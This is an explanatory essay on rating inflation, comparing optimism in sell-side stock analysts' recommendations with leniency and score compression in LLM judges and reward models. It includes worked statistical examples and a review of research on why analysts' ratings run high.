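# Rating inflation in AI judges and reward models, compared with the optimism of stock analysts

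## Stock analysts, AI judges and reward models: what each one rates and for whom

Rating inflation is the tendency of graders, whether people or systems, to give higher marks than the work deserves. It is well documented among stock analysts. Those who work for banks and brokerages have long recommended most of the shares they cover and have seldom told investors to sell. Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, now do a great deal of grading too. They mark essays, compare the answers of other models and supply the scores developers use to train new ones. If their marks are also too high, tests overstate how well AI systems perform, and training rewards work that a stricter grader would have rejected. Regulators and economists have been measuring analysts' optimism and trying to reduce it since the late 1990s, and their experience may apply to machines.

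### What a stock analyst publishes

A sell-side analyst works for a bank or brokerage and publishes ratings of companies for investors to use. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), which the US Government Accountability Office wrote for Congress, separates this group from buy-side analysts, who advise the mutual funds and other money managers that employ them, and from independent analysts, whose firms typically do not underwrite the shares they write about. (To underwrite shares is to arrange their issue and sell them to investors.)

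A sell-side analyst usually follows one industry and studies each company's expected earnings, revenue, cash flow and general health. The resulting report normally contains a recommendation, an earnings forecast and a target price.

The recommendation is a label such as "buy", "hold" or "sell". Each firm defines its own scale. GAO gives the example of one firm with five ratings (buy, outperform, neutral, underperform, avoid) and another with four (strong buy, buy, hold, sell), so a "buy" from one firm may not mean the same as a "buy" from another. *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that firms must therefore define their terms, and must also disclose what percentage of their ratings amount to buy, hold and sell.

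An earnings forecast predicts a company's profit per share. In early December 2026, forecasts for the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, implied record earnings of $427.70 a share for 2027, according to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). FactSet, the data firm whose figures MarketWatch reported, also found that over 25 years, forecasts at the start of a year were 5.9% too high on average, and too high in 16 of the 25 years. FactSet could calculate this because companies eventually publish their actual earnings, but there is no equivalent figure for checking a "buy" rating.

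The target price is the price the analyst expects the share to reach, often within about a year. In principle, the earnings forecast, target price and recommendation are consistent with one another. Two of the studies that GAO reviewed assume that an analyst uses the earnings forecast to estimate what the share is worth, compares that value with the current price and recommends accordingly.

The rocket company SpaceX, which listed its shares on June 12, 2026, is a recent example. The underwriters' analysts could not publish until a "quiet period" ended, and many of them published on July 7. Troise (2026) reported in *Wall Street banks are sky-high about SpaceX, but investors remain cautious* that almost all of them recommended the stock and expected it to pass $200 within 12 to 18 months. It was trading at about $152. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which helped lead the $86 billion offering,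 set targets of $205 and $300, according to Zhao (赵) in *静默期一结束，华尔街便迫不及待唱多SpaceX*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. Raymond James, another investment bank, expected $800 eventually. All three banks were bullish, but the highest of these targets was almost four times the lowest. MoffettNathanson, an equity research firm, was one of the few to rate the stock neutral, with a target of $131.

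None of this proves that the underwriters' analysts rated SpaceX more favorably than they thought it deserved, because a bank that thought poorly of the company might not have competed for the job.

Fund managers and ordinary savers read these reports, and a popular analyst's remark on television can move a share price by itself. The SEC notes that brokerages usually give research away and earn the money back indirectly. A favourable report can bring in commissions by prompting clients to trade, and it can help the brokerage win underwriting business from the company under review. That company may therefore be a customer of the analyst's employer, or one the employer wants.

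### What an AI judge does

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score, grade or compare pieces of work. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It spread because human evaluation is costly and hard to scale (*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, 2026).

The output can be a score, a choice between two answers, a ranking or a written critique. For scoring, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, work with a prompt that contains a description of the task, the item to grade, a rubric that explains what each score means and, optionally, a reference answer. Here is an invented prompt of that general shape, without the reference answer:

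> Grade the response below by the rubric. Give a sentence of feedback, then a whole number from 1 to 5.
>
> *Instruction:* Explain in two sentences why leaves turn yellow in autumn.
>
> *Response:* Leaves turn yellow because the tree stops making chlorophyll, the green pigment. Cold air then dyes them yellow.
>
> *Rubric:* 1 = wrong throughout. 2 = mostly wrong. 3 = partly right, with a serious mistake. 4 = right, with a small slip. 5 = right and clear.

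An AI judge might write that a response's first sentence is correct and its second is not, then give the response a 3. A 4 would have seemed about as reasonable. To call the 4 too high, we need something to compare it with, such as the score that careful human graders give the same response.

The score also depends on details of the prompt unrelated to the work. When Li and colleagues reordered the rubric's levels or replaced the digits with letters, the scores shifted, though many of the effects were small. For example, listing the levels from 5 down to 1 raised the rank correlation between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o and those of human graders from 0.57 to 0.59 on one set of tasks, where 1 means identical rankings.

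Many judge scores are used in benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers and buyers compare models. One of these, GDPval-AA, consists of 220 office tasks that require a model to produce files. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares the results in pairs, and the wins and losses determine each model's Elo rating, a type of rating also used to rank chess players. The firm fixes the scale by setting one model's rating at 1600.

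Other scores reach the people who decide whether to release a model. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic (2026) stated that the findings would inform the release of later models. One of the tests is a broad behavioural audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an investigator model puts the new model through 2,300 sessions of simulated scenarios, and a separate judge model scores its actions on roughly 30 dimensions, including honesty and safety. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, but the reason it gave was the large increase in the model's capabilities, not the audit scores.

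Researchers also use AI judges to filter data. *DKL* (2026), a method of teaching a model the contents of books, used a Llama model to rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and kept only those that scored 10. The judge gave a 10 to 313 of 425 pairs for one book and 1,554 of 2,269 for another, or about seven in ten. Most of the pairs may have been good, but the judge also gave a 10 to about 29% of those that human annotators had marked as ill-formed.

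### What a reward model does

The remaining use of machine scores is in training, where they usually come from a reward model. The reward model gives an answer a number, and training is designed to raise that number.

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, and a person or another model marks the better answer in each pair. The developers then adjust the reward model until it tends to give the preferred answer a higher number than the rejected one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this procedure as using only the difference between the two numbers. A reward of 7 is therefore neither high nor low in itself, and it is not obvious what rating inflation would mean for such a model.

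Once built, the reward model can be used to pick the best of several drafts or to train a language model by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, repeating the cycle many times. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual objective, which also includes a penalty for moving too far from the language model's starting point. The algorithm moves the language model towards whatever scores highly, whether or not the score is deserved, with no investor to discount scores that look too good.

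AI judges and reward models now overlap. *Open Rubric System* (2026) says that reward models that output a single number are still the standard choice in training from human feedback, but that this format compresses very different preferences into one figure. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes two alternatives: reward models that write out a rationale, and AI judges that check an answer against a list of criteria and add up the results. Such a judge serves as a reward model, so any leniency it has affects the next model's behaviour as well as its test results.

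### The argument from analysts to machines

The case for treating analysts as a guide to AI judges and reward models rests on three premises:

1. Machine raters show the same pattern as analysts, with scores that are high and bunched together.
2. The pattern has the same kind of cause.
3. What reduced it among analysts will reduce it in machines.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold.

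There is some evidence that AI judges rate too high. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), their scores were on average 0.46 points higher than those of 26 experts from the payments industry. But *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that individual judges differed greatly in strictness, so the claim may be true of only some models. Even a strict judge could be influenced by the pressures that act on analysts. For example, it might mark more leniently when the prompt mentions that a student will lose a scholarship by failing, yet still give a lower mark than a human teacher would.

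If an AI judge's scores do run high, the cause could be relational pressure, the usual explanation for analysts' optimism. This pressure comes from the rater's tie to the rated party or from what the rating will do to that party. But a judge with no tie to anyone could give equally generous scores because of training pressure, which comes from the data and rewards that developers used to make the rater. For example, if the people who supplied its training preferences liked agreeable answers, it may have learned to be agreeable. Relational pressure should weaken when the judge isn't told whose work it is grading or what depends on the score, whereas a habit from training should persist.

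The cause of inflated ratings matters more for some remedies than for others. A forced distribution fixes the share of rated items that must fall in each category. This limits the number of top marks whatever the rater's reason for giving them, so it could work on AI judges and reward models even if their leniency has entirely different causes from that of analysts. Separating analysts from investment bankers helps only if the bankers contributed to the inflation.

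It is also uncertain how much the remedies reduced analysts' optimism. GAO cites research in which the ratio of buy to sell recommendations fell from 35 to 1 at one point to 3 to 1 in June 2003. The decline began in mid-2000, almost two years before the SEC approved the first of the new rules on conflicts of interest in May 2002, so the rules can't explain all of it. After the rules came in, buy recommendations fell more sharply at firms that had settled with regulators over such conflicts than at other firms, which is better evidence that the rules had an effect.

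The main objection to the comparison is that an AI judge has no career, clients or salary, so it can't be pressured through them as an analyst can. The investigations that led to the 2003 settlement alleged that investment bankers had evaluated analysts' performance and so influenced their pay.

The people who run the judge do have interests, though. A developer that tests its own model chooses the judge and writes the prompt, and it may well want a good result. The counterpart to the conflicted bank, if there is one, is therefore more likely to be the developer than the judge. The judge may also be closely related to the model under test. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of that model, objects that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

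*LLM Judges as Raters* warns that the company providing an AI judge can change it without notice, and one judge became unavailable partway through that study. But AI judges are far easier to experiment on than people. A researcher can give a judge the same essay a thousand times and change only the sentence about who will see the mark, whereas an analyst would remember the essay from earlier trials.

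## What it means for ratings to be lenient or compressed

Ratings that are too high and ratings that are too close together are separate faults, and a rater can have one without the other. A simple equation keeps them apart:

score = *a* + *b* × quality + noise

Quality here is the score that a stated reference, such as a panel of careful human graders, gives the same work. Noise is random variation in a judge's scores, as when it gives the same essay a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next. A judge that matches the reference perfectly has *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and no noise.

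Leniency means that a judge's scores are on average higher than the reference's for the same work. In the simplest case, *a* is positive and *b*, the slope of the line, is 1, so all work gets the same bonus. The opposite of leniency is severity. Scale compression means that *b* is below 1, so the judge's scores differ less between good and bad work than the reference scores do. A ceiling is a top category so full that it no longer separates good work from excellent work. A straight line can't describe a ceiling, because scores rise with quality only until they reach the top of the scale.

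The table shows how four invented judges would mark the same four essays out of 10, leaving noise aside.

| | Poor essay | Middling essay | Good essay | Excellent essay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Constant shift (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Central tendency (*a* = 2.5, *b* = 0.5) | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Lenient and compressed (*a* = 5, *b* = 0.5) | 6 | 7.5 | 9 | 9.5 | 8 |
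| Lenient with a ceiling (*a* = 3, *b* = 1) | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 8.25 |

Central tendency is a form of compression in which ratings stay near the middle of the scale. It can look like leniency or severity depending on the work. The central-tendency judge in the table rates the poor and middling essays 0.75 points too high and the other two 1.75 points too low. Unless the slope is 1, a claim that a judge is lenient holds only for the mix of work used to test it. *Just Ask the Model* reports this kind of compression in GPT-5 Pro's ratings of research papers, although on several criteria the model agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

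Ratings also often hit a ceiling. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that when judges rate single answers without a reference answer, their scores bunch near the top of the scale and often tie. Analysts' labels can have the same problem. For instance, a "buy" label doesn't show how far apart the bullish banks' price targets for SpaceX were.

A set of ratings can also be too high on average even if no single rating is too high. If analysts stop covering the companies they think badly of, the average of the remaining ratings will rise. Comparing those ratings one by one with a reference would not reveal this selection effect. Detecting it requires ratings for the missing companies.

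Noise differs from leniency and compression because averaging reduces it. If a judge scores the same answer twenty times, the mean is steadier than a single score, but any leniency or compression remains.

### When a narrow range does harm

Suppose one judge gives three essays 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2, and always gets the order right. Another uses the whole scale from 1 to 10, but at random. The first judge's scores are far more useful because they show the correct order, which no rescaling could recover from the random scores. If the narrow range is a problem, subtracting 8 and multiplying by 10 turns the first judge's scores into 0, 1 and 2.

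The harm therefore depends on how large real differences are relative to the noise. If two essays differ in quality by *d*, their scores differ on average by *b* × *d*, where *b* is the judge's slope. The ratio of that difference to the noise's standard deviation determines how often the better essay gets the higher score. For two essays one point apart, with independent, normally distributed noise, a judge with a slope of 0.1 and noise of 0.01 will almost always order them correctly, while a judge with a slope of 1 and noise of 3 will do so about 59% of the time, not much better than chance. Stretching the scores afterwards multiplies the differences and the noise by the same factor, so the judge still orders the essays correctly just as often.

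A narrow range of scores usually loses information because the scores are rounded. If the first judge had to give whole numbers, all three essays would get an 8. The model's probabilities may still contain some of the lost detail. One method in *Reference-Free Rating* averages the possible whole-number scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it, so a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 9 become 8.3. This can break a tie, but it helps only if the extra decimals track quality.

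How well a judge can rank essays depends on the essays as well as the judge, since even an excellent judge will struggle to order ones that are nearly identical. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten required points. Its verdicts were wrong 4.72% of the time. Zhu then simulated judges with the same error rate. Their KR-20, a standard measure of a test's internal consistency, was 0.01 when the answers were all about equally good and 0.68 when they differed widely. A low KR-20 may therefore mean only that the answers were alike. On the real answers, the model's verdicts and error-free verdicts gave almost exactly the same KR-20, 0.52.

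### How leniency towards bad work produces compression

Many judges only pass or fail an answer, and developers report the share that passes. Two rates describe such a judge. The true positive rate is the share of good answers it passes, and the true negative rate is the share of bad answers it rejects.

A judge might pass 96% of good answers and 75% of bad ones, which gives it a true negative rate of 25%. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found similar rates when language models checked feedback on students' code. Such a judge might grade two models, one that is right 92.5% of the time and another that is right 60% of the time.

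- For the better model, the judge passes 96% of the 92.5% that are right and 75% of the 7.5% that are wrong. That makes 88.8 + 5.6 = 94.4%.
- For the weaker model, it passes 96% of the 60% that are right and 75% of the 40% that are wrong. That makes 57.6 + 30 = 87.6%.

The real gap between the two models is 32.5 points, but the reported gap is 6.8. The judge inflates both models' scores, the weaker model's far more, because that model gives more of the bad answers that the judge overrates.

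Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula, which is the straight line again:

expected pass rate = (1 − true negative rate) + (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1) × true share of good answers

In the example, *a* is 0.75 and *b* is 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21. Every real difference between models shrinks to about a fifth of its size, so a lead of 2.5 points becomes half a point. A judge that passes everything or decides by coin toss has a slope of 0, so its ratings can't show which model is better.

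This kind of compression makes it harder to tell which of the two models is better, because the gap between their scores shrinks but the random variation from testing on a limited number of answers doesn't. A tester who relied on the judge would need about twelve times as many answers to be as sure as one who knew which answers were right.

The formula also implies that an imperfect judge overrates models below a certain level of accuracy and underrates those above it, as Lee and colleagues show. In the example, that level is 94.9%. A model that is right 99% of the time would appear to score 95.8%, because the judge wrongly fails 4% of its good answers and the model gives too few bad answers for wrongly passed ones to offset the loss. Even a very lenient judge can therefore slightly underrate the best models.

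Not all lenient judges compress this much. In Zhu's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 credited answers with 10.4% of the points they were missing and overlooked only 0.1% of the points they contained. Almost all its errors favoured the answer, but its slope was still about 0.9.

A judge can also compress scores because it doesn't know the right answer. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) used benchmark questions with known solutions. Without the solution, the judges gave correct answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and incorrect ones 2.32. With it, they gave 4.90 and 1.60. If correct answers deserve a 5 and incorrect ones a 1, the slope of the judges' scores against the deserved scores rose from 0.40 to about 0.83. The average over the two kinds of answer hardly moved, from 3.1 to 3.25, so not knowing the solution had compressed the scores without making them more lenient. Telling these judges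 to be stricter would presumably have helped little, since they would still have lacked the solutions.

### Which uses a constant shift harms

If one judge scores everything and adds the same amount to each score, the ranking stays the same. The gaps between scores also stay the same, as long as none reaches the top of the scale. The shift does harm when someone compares a score with a fixed number or with a different judge's score.

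The effect of a shift in ratings is clearest at a pass mark. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of essay scoring, 56% of all the essays would have passed on the human scores but failed on one severe judge's scores. Ratings from the same judge can also shift when the scale changes. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that altering one feature of the rating scale moved scores by about a tenth of the range and put about 20% of texts in a different category.

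Changing the judge can distort trends for the same reason. When the essay audit replaced one version of Claude Sonnet with the next, scores for the same essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000. A school that made this change between two terms would think its pupils had become much worse at writing. A developer who switches to a more lenient judge can see a false improvement, which may be harder to notice because it is welcome.

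Investors can correct for a constant shift in analysts' ratings if they know about it. If a firm rates every share one step too high, for example, they can read "buy" as "hold". But if the firm rates nearly every share "buy", investors can't tell from the label which shares the analysts prefer, however well they understand the bias.

Adding a constant, such as 3, to every reward doesn't change which draft a reward model scores highest, or which behaviour gets the most reward in reinforcement learning. Inflation in a reward model therefore matters only if it is uneven. For example, it might raise the scores of bad answers relative to good ones, or favour one kind of answer, such as a flattering one. Compression can matter even when it is uniform, because halving every difference in reward is equivalent to doubling the penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Developers can undo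 this by lowering the penalty, provided that the differences are still large enough to distinguish from noise.

### How measurements of leniency and compression go wrong

Researchers often check a judge by correlating its scores with human ones. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, and it doesn't change if a judge adds 100 points to every score or halves the gaps between scores. The 12 judges in the essay audit had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores were up to 219 points apart on the 1,000-point scale.

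Rank correlation also doesn't measure the slope, which can be too steep as well as too shallow. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) studied language models that tidy up the output of decompilers, programs that turn machine code back into readable source code. An AI judge and a human ranked the versions similarly, with a correlation of 0.77, but the gap between the judge's scores for raw and tidied code was 2.8 times as large as the human's. Only one person rated the code, and that person rated only 20 pairs, so it is unclear whether the judge exaggerated the improvement or the human understated it.

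Measures of absolute agreement detect leniency better than ordinary correlation does. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the average scores of six models with those of 12 graduate students, using a form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) that counts a constant shift as disagreement. For a set of summaries, the ordinary correlation was fairly high, but the ICC was at most 0.58 on each of the three scales tested. The ICC also depends on how much the items differ. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models and students were about a tenth of the scale apart both on the summaries and on pairs of sentences rated for similarity, yet the ICC for the sentences was 0.91.

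The share of verdicts on which the judge and humans agree can also mislead. In the worked example, the judge would agree with the humans on 90.7% of the better model's answers, but a judge that passed every answer would agree on 92.5%.

Random errors in human scores can make a perfect AI judge look compressed. Suppose 100 essays all deserve a 5, but a human grader errs by one point each time, giving half of them a 4 and the other half a 6. A perfect judge gives them all a 5. Compared with the human scores, it seems a point too generous to the essays that got a 4 and a point too harsh on those that got a 6, even though all the essays are equally good.

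An unusually low score is, on average, partly due to bad luck, so a fresh rating of the same work will tend to be higher. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the reference, which is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences in quality. The measured slope equals the true slope multiplied by the reliability, so if the reliability is 80%, a perfect judge, whose true slope is 1, appears to have a slope of 0.8.

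A second human grader can help a researcher check whether compression is real. The researcher sorts the essays by the first grader's scores but compares the judge's scores with the second grader's. In the example, the second grader gives the essays that got a 4 an average of 5, because that grader's errors are unrelated to the sorting. The judge also gives them a 5, so the false compression disappears. This works only if the two graders' errors are independent. If both overrate long essays, some of the false compression will remain.

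*LLM Judges as Raters* shows how much the check can matter. On a set of Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest. Regression to the mean must account for some of this apparent compression, because each essay had only one human score. The audit could apply the check to four sets of English essays because two trained graders had marked each essay. All 11 judges still compressed the scores on two sets. The third set showed no compression, and on the fourth most judges spread the scores more widely than the human graders did. Whether the judges compressed scores therefore depended on the essays and the rubric.

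The limits of a rating scale can also make an unbiased judge look biased. On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge can mistakenly score work that deserves a 5 too low, but not too high. Suppose a judge errs a point too high a quarter of the time and a point too low a quarter of the time, and any score above 5 or below 1 is recorded as 5 or 1. Work that deserves a 5 will then average 4.75 and work that deserves a 1 will average 1.25, so the judge will seem to avoid the extremes.

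The limits of a rating scale can also distort an experiment. Suppose that mentioning a student's scholarship in the prompt leads a judge to raise every score by one point where the scale allows. Weak essays rise from 6 to 7 out of 10, but strong essays that average 9.5 can rise only to 10. The judge appears to be more lenient toward weak students, but only because the scale stops at 10.

This comparison of two changes is called difference-in-differences, and economists have long used it to study the effects of policies. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, warn that it is problematic for outcomes with limits and recommend statistical models designed for them. Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, points out that the difference between two ordered categories isn't well defined. A move from "hold" to "buy"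 may not be the same size as one from "sell" to "hold".

*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether chatbots encourage users to form one-sided emotional bonds with them, found compressed ratings at the bottom of the scale. Two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the second rarely gave a 0, even to replies that the first rated as keeping a proper distance. The average score in the control condition was therefore 1.21 with the second judge, compared with 0.29 with the first, which left less room for the treatment to raise scores. Some effects shrank and others reversed, especially for the Claude models, which had the lowest control scores. A researcher who used only the second judge could have drawn the opposite conclusion about those models.

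Compression can look like favouritism even when no score is near a limit. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) examined whether reviewers who use AI are especially generous to papers written with AI. If those papers are weaker on average, a reviewer whose scores are compressed will be more generous to them than to other papers, regardless of how they were written. To find out whether AI authorship itself matters, a researcher has to compare papers of equal quality.

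## How optimistic stock analysts are, and why

In 2000, near the top of the dot-com boom, 74% of sell-side analysts' recommendations were buys and only 2% were sells. These figures come from *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (University of Michigan, 2004), a summary of research later published as *Buys, holds, and sells* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2006). The research covered 438,000 recommendations on more than 12,000 companies from 463 banks and brokerages. The share of buys then fell for three years, and it has since risen again. On September 4, 2026, most of the 12,924 ratings on S&P 500 companies, or about 26 per company, were buys, according to FactSet's weekly report *Earnings Insight* (Butters, 2026).

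| | Buy | Hold | Sell | Buys for each sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in 2000 | 74% | 24% | 2% | 37 |
| End of June 2003 | 42% | 41% | 17% | 2.5 |
| September 4, 2026 (S&P 500 only) | 59.2% | 35.9% | 4.9% | 12 |

The 2026 figures cover only large companies, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. In *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*, Butters put the share of buy ratings in mid-June 2026 at 59.4%, against a five-year average of 55.8%. If that share held to the end of the month, it would be the second-highest month-end figure since at least 2010, after May's 59.5%.

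A high percentage of buy ratings shows leniency only if it exceeds the percentage of stocks that deserve one, which depends on how the firm defines "buy". If a buy is a stock that will beat the market, 74% is hard to defend, since about half of all stocks, and often fewer, do that in a typical year. If "buy" only means a good return, most stocks could deserve it in a good year. The definition can change the figures a great deal. Institutional Investor, a finance magazine, reported that Morgan Stanley's analysts went from 64% buys, 36% holds and no sells one year to 33% buys, 45% holds and 22% sells the next, after the bank overhauled its rating system.

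The shortage of sells in 2000 is harder to excuse. The Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and in hindsight far more than 2% of companies deserved a "sell". Analysts might have failed to foresee the crash, as many investors did. They do still distinguish between industries. In September 2026, 69% of ratings on information technology companies were buys, compared with 44% for consumer staples companies.

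### Earnings forecasts start too high and end too low

Analysts' earnings forecasts tend to be too high at the start of the year, but they usually fall as the results approach and tend to be too low by the time companies report. Butters found that forecasts for a quarter's earnings fell during that quarter by an average of 2.2% over the past five years and 4.2% over the past twenty. In the second quarter of 2026, 87% of S&P 500 companies beat their forecasts. The May issue of FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) gives an average of 78% over five years and 75% over ten.

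Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $1.10 a share, cut their forecast to $1.00 by the day before the announcement, and then see the company report $1.03. The early forecast was 7 cents too high and the last one 3 cents too low, so researchers could find the same analysts optimistic or pessimistic about the same company, depending on which forecasts they studied.

Companies help bring forecasts down. Many publish guidance, which is their own estimate of coming earnings. Over the past ten years, only 42% of companies that issued quarterly guidance set it above the analysts' average forecast, and the others pulled expectations down. The third quarter of 2026 was an exception, as 63% guided above the average and forecasts rose 1.3% between the end of June and early September.

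In *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004) tested whether managers gain from the pattern. The fall to a beatable forecast was most pronounced when the company or its insiders sold shares after the announcement, which is when a pleasant surprise is worth most to them. An analyst who wanted to please managers would therefore combine a high rating with a low final forecast, while one who was merely too optimistic about the company would set both too high.

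Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014) used this difference to separate the two kinds of analyst in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* They found that many analysts combined overly positive recommendations with less optimistic forecasts, and that this combination was related to measures of conflicting interests. This is some of the best evidence that analysts shade their ratings, or publish higher ratings than they privately believe are right. It is indirect, though, because nobody can observe what analysts privately believe. In *Broker Trading Volume*, Lehmer, Lourie and Shanthikumar (2019) concede that it is almost impossible to prove that a conflict of interest influenced any analyst.

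Ratings can also be too high without shading. An analyst may sincerely overrate a company, or may rate every company fairly but publish only the favourable ratings, which is the selection effect. Most proposed causes of analysts' optimism are compatible with more than one of these three mechanisms.

### Underwriting ties

The best-known explanation is that analysts favour companies whose shares their own bank underwrites. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. In the month after the quiet period, the lead underwriters' analysts issued 50% more buy recommendations than analysts at other firms. The shares that the underwriters' analysts recommended had on average been falling beforehand, while those recommended by other analysts had been rising.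 The underwriters' recommendations also performed worse afterwards.

Most of the underwriting banks also recommended companies that other banks had brought to market, so Michaely and Womack could compare how each bank's analysts did with its own clients and with other banks' clients. At most of these banks, the analysts' recommendations did better when the company was another bank's client, a gap that poor judgment in general can't explain.

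The optimism could still be sincere. A company choosing an underwriter may pick the bank whose analyst already thinks most highly of it. That analyst will tend to be too optimistic about this company, even if they are sensible about others, for the same reason that the winner of an auction tends to have overestimated the prize. Comparing a bank's clients with its non-clients can't rule this out. Most of the investment professionals Michaely and Womack surveyed blamed the conflict of interest, but their opinion doesn't settle whether the optimism is sincere either.

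Later comparisons found the same difference between underwriters and other firms. UC Davis' *Analysts Tied to Investment Banking More Often Urge Buys* reports the difference in a preliminary analysis of recommendations from 1996 to 2000. In a study summarised by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, over 90% of lead underwriters' first ratings of a company were buys, compared with 75% at independent brokers. Adjusted for risk, the underwriters' buy and hold recommendations also did about 0.25% a month worse.

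These figures suggest that underwriting ties raise ratings but explain only part of the optimism, since three-quarters of the independent brokers' first ratings were also buys. The ties are also rare. An earlier draft of *Broker Trading Volume* cites Hong and Kubik's finding that only 3% of the stocks an analyst followed belonged to companies that had an underwriting relationship with the analyst's firm. If every one of those stocks got an undeserved "buy", the overall share of buys would rise by only 3 percentage points.

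That calculation leaves out companies the bank hopes to win as clients, which might be far more numerous. But *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates* (Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm, 2006) found no evidence that aggressive recommendations helped banks win underwriting business, which depended mainly on existing relationships. Banks might have pressed their analysts anyway, believing it would help. Still, the University of Michigan summary describes the surge in buy ratings before 2000 as industry-wide, occurring both at the ten largest banks that regulators punished in the 2003 settlement and at brokers they did not punish.

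### Trading commissions

Trading commissions give brokerages a reason to prefer optimism about nearly every stock their analysts cover, even if they do no underwriting. Any client with money can act on a "buy", but only clients who already own the share can easily act on a "sell". Others would have to sell short, which means borrowing the share to sell it, and this is costly. A favourable report can therefore generate more trades.

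Jackson (2005), in *Trade Generation, Reputation, and Sell-Side Analysts*, used Australian data linking analysts to their brokers' trading and found that optimistic analysts generated more trading for their firms. Analysts with high reputations did too, and accuracy improved an analyst's reputation. So an analyst could raise commissions quickly by being optimistic, or more slowly by building a reputation for accuracy. Jackson concluded that optimism could persist even without underwriting ties.

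In *Which Types of Analyst Firms Are More Optimistic?*, Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006) compared firms by how they paid for research. Analysts at investment banks were less optimistic than those at brokerages that did no underwriting, which suggests that underwriting was not the main cause of optimism. Analysts at the most prestigious underwriters were especially restrained. Analysts at firms that served individual investors were more optimistic than those at firms with only institutional clients.

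This is consistent with Michaely and Womack. A bank may favour its few underwriting clients but be more cautious about the hundreds of other companies it covers, perhaps to protect its reputation. A brokerage with no underwriting business depends more on commissions, and savers may be easier to persuade than fund managers. But firms also differ in many other ways, such as size and culture, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of commissions.

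Lehmer and colleagues could look within firms because they had daily trading data for 18 large brokerages from 2011 to 2015. They measured each broker's share of the trading in a stock around the time its analyst published an earnings forecast. With other features of the forecast and analyst held constant, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of optimism raised that share by 1.1% of its average, so a broker that usually handled 5% of the trading in a stock would handle about 5.06%. Accuracy raised the share at least as much, by 1.3% for the same move in percentile.

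The analysts' later behaviour is more revealing than these small effects. When analysts changed firms, some of the trading moved with them. Those who generated less trading were more likely to move to a smaller or lower-status firm the following year. Analysts whose optimistic forecasts had brought in more trading became more optimistic the next year, but those whose accuracy had brought in trading did not become more accurate. Lehmer and colleagues suggest that anyone can raise a forecast, but becoming more accurate takes too much effort to achieve in a year or two. There is no obvious reason for sincere optimism to increase after it has proved profitable, so the finding points to shading. However, the finding concerns earnings forecasts, and ratings may respond differently.

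### Access to managers and pressure from shareholders

Analysts also depend on the companies they rate for information. Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, showed how an analyst could become more accurate by being slightly too optimistic. The usual measure of a forecast's inaccuracy is its mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose an analyst with no access to a company's managers makes unbiased forecasts with a standard deviation of 10 cents. The mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is 0 + 100 = 100. If forecasting 3 cents too high on average persuades the managers to talk to the analyst, and what they say reduces the standard deviation to 8 cents, the error falls to 9 + 64 = 73, so investors get a forecast that is biased but closer to the truth on average.

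Lim's model predicts that analysts will be more optimistic about companies where information from managers is most valuable, such as small companies that few other analysts follow. The forecasts Lim examined fit this prediction. The optimism is deliberate, so it counts as shading, although in this case the reader can gain from it.

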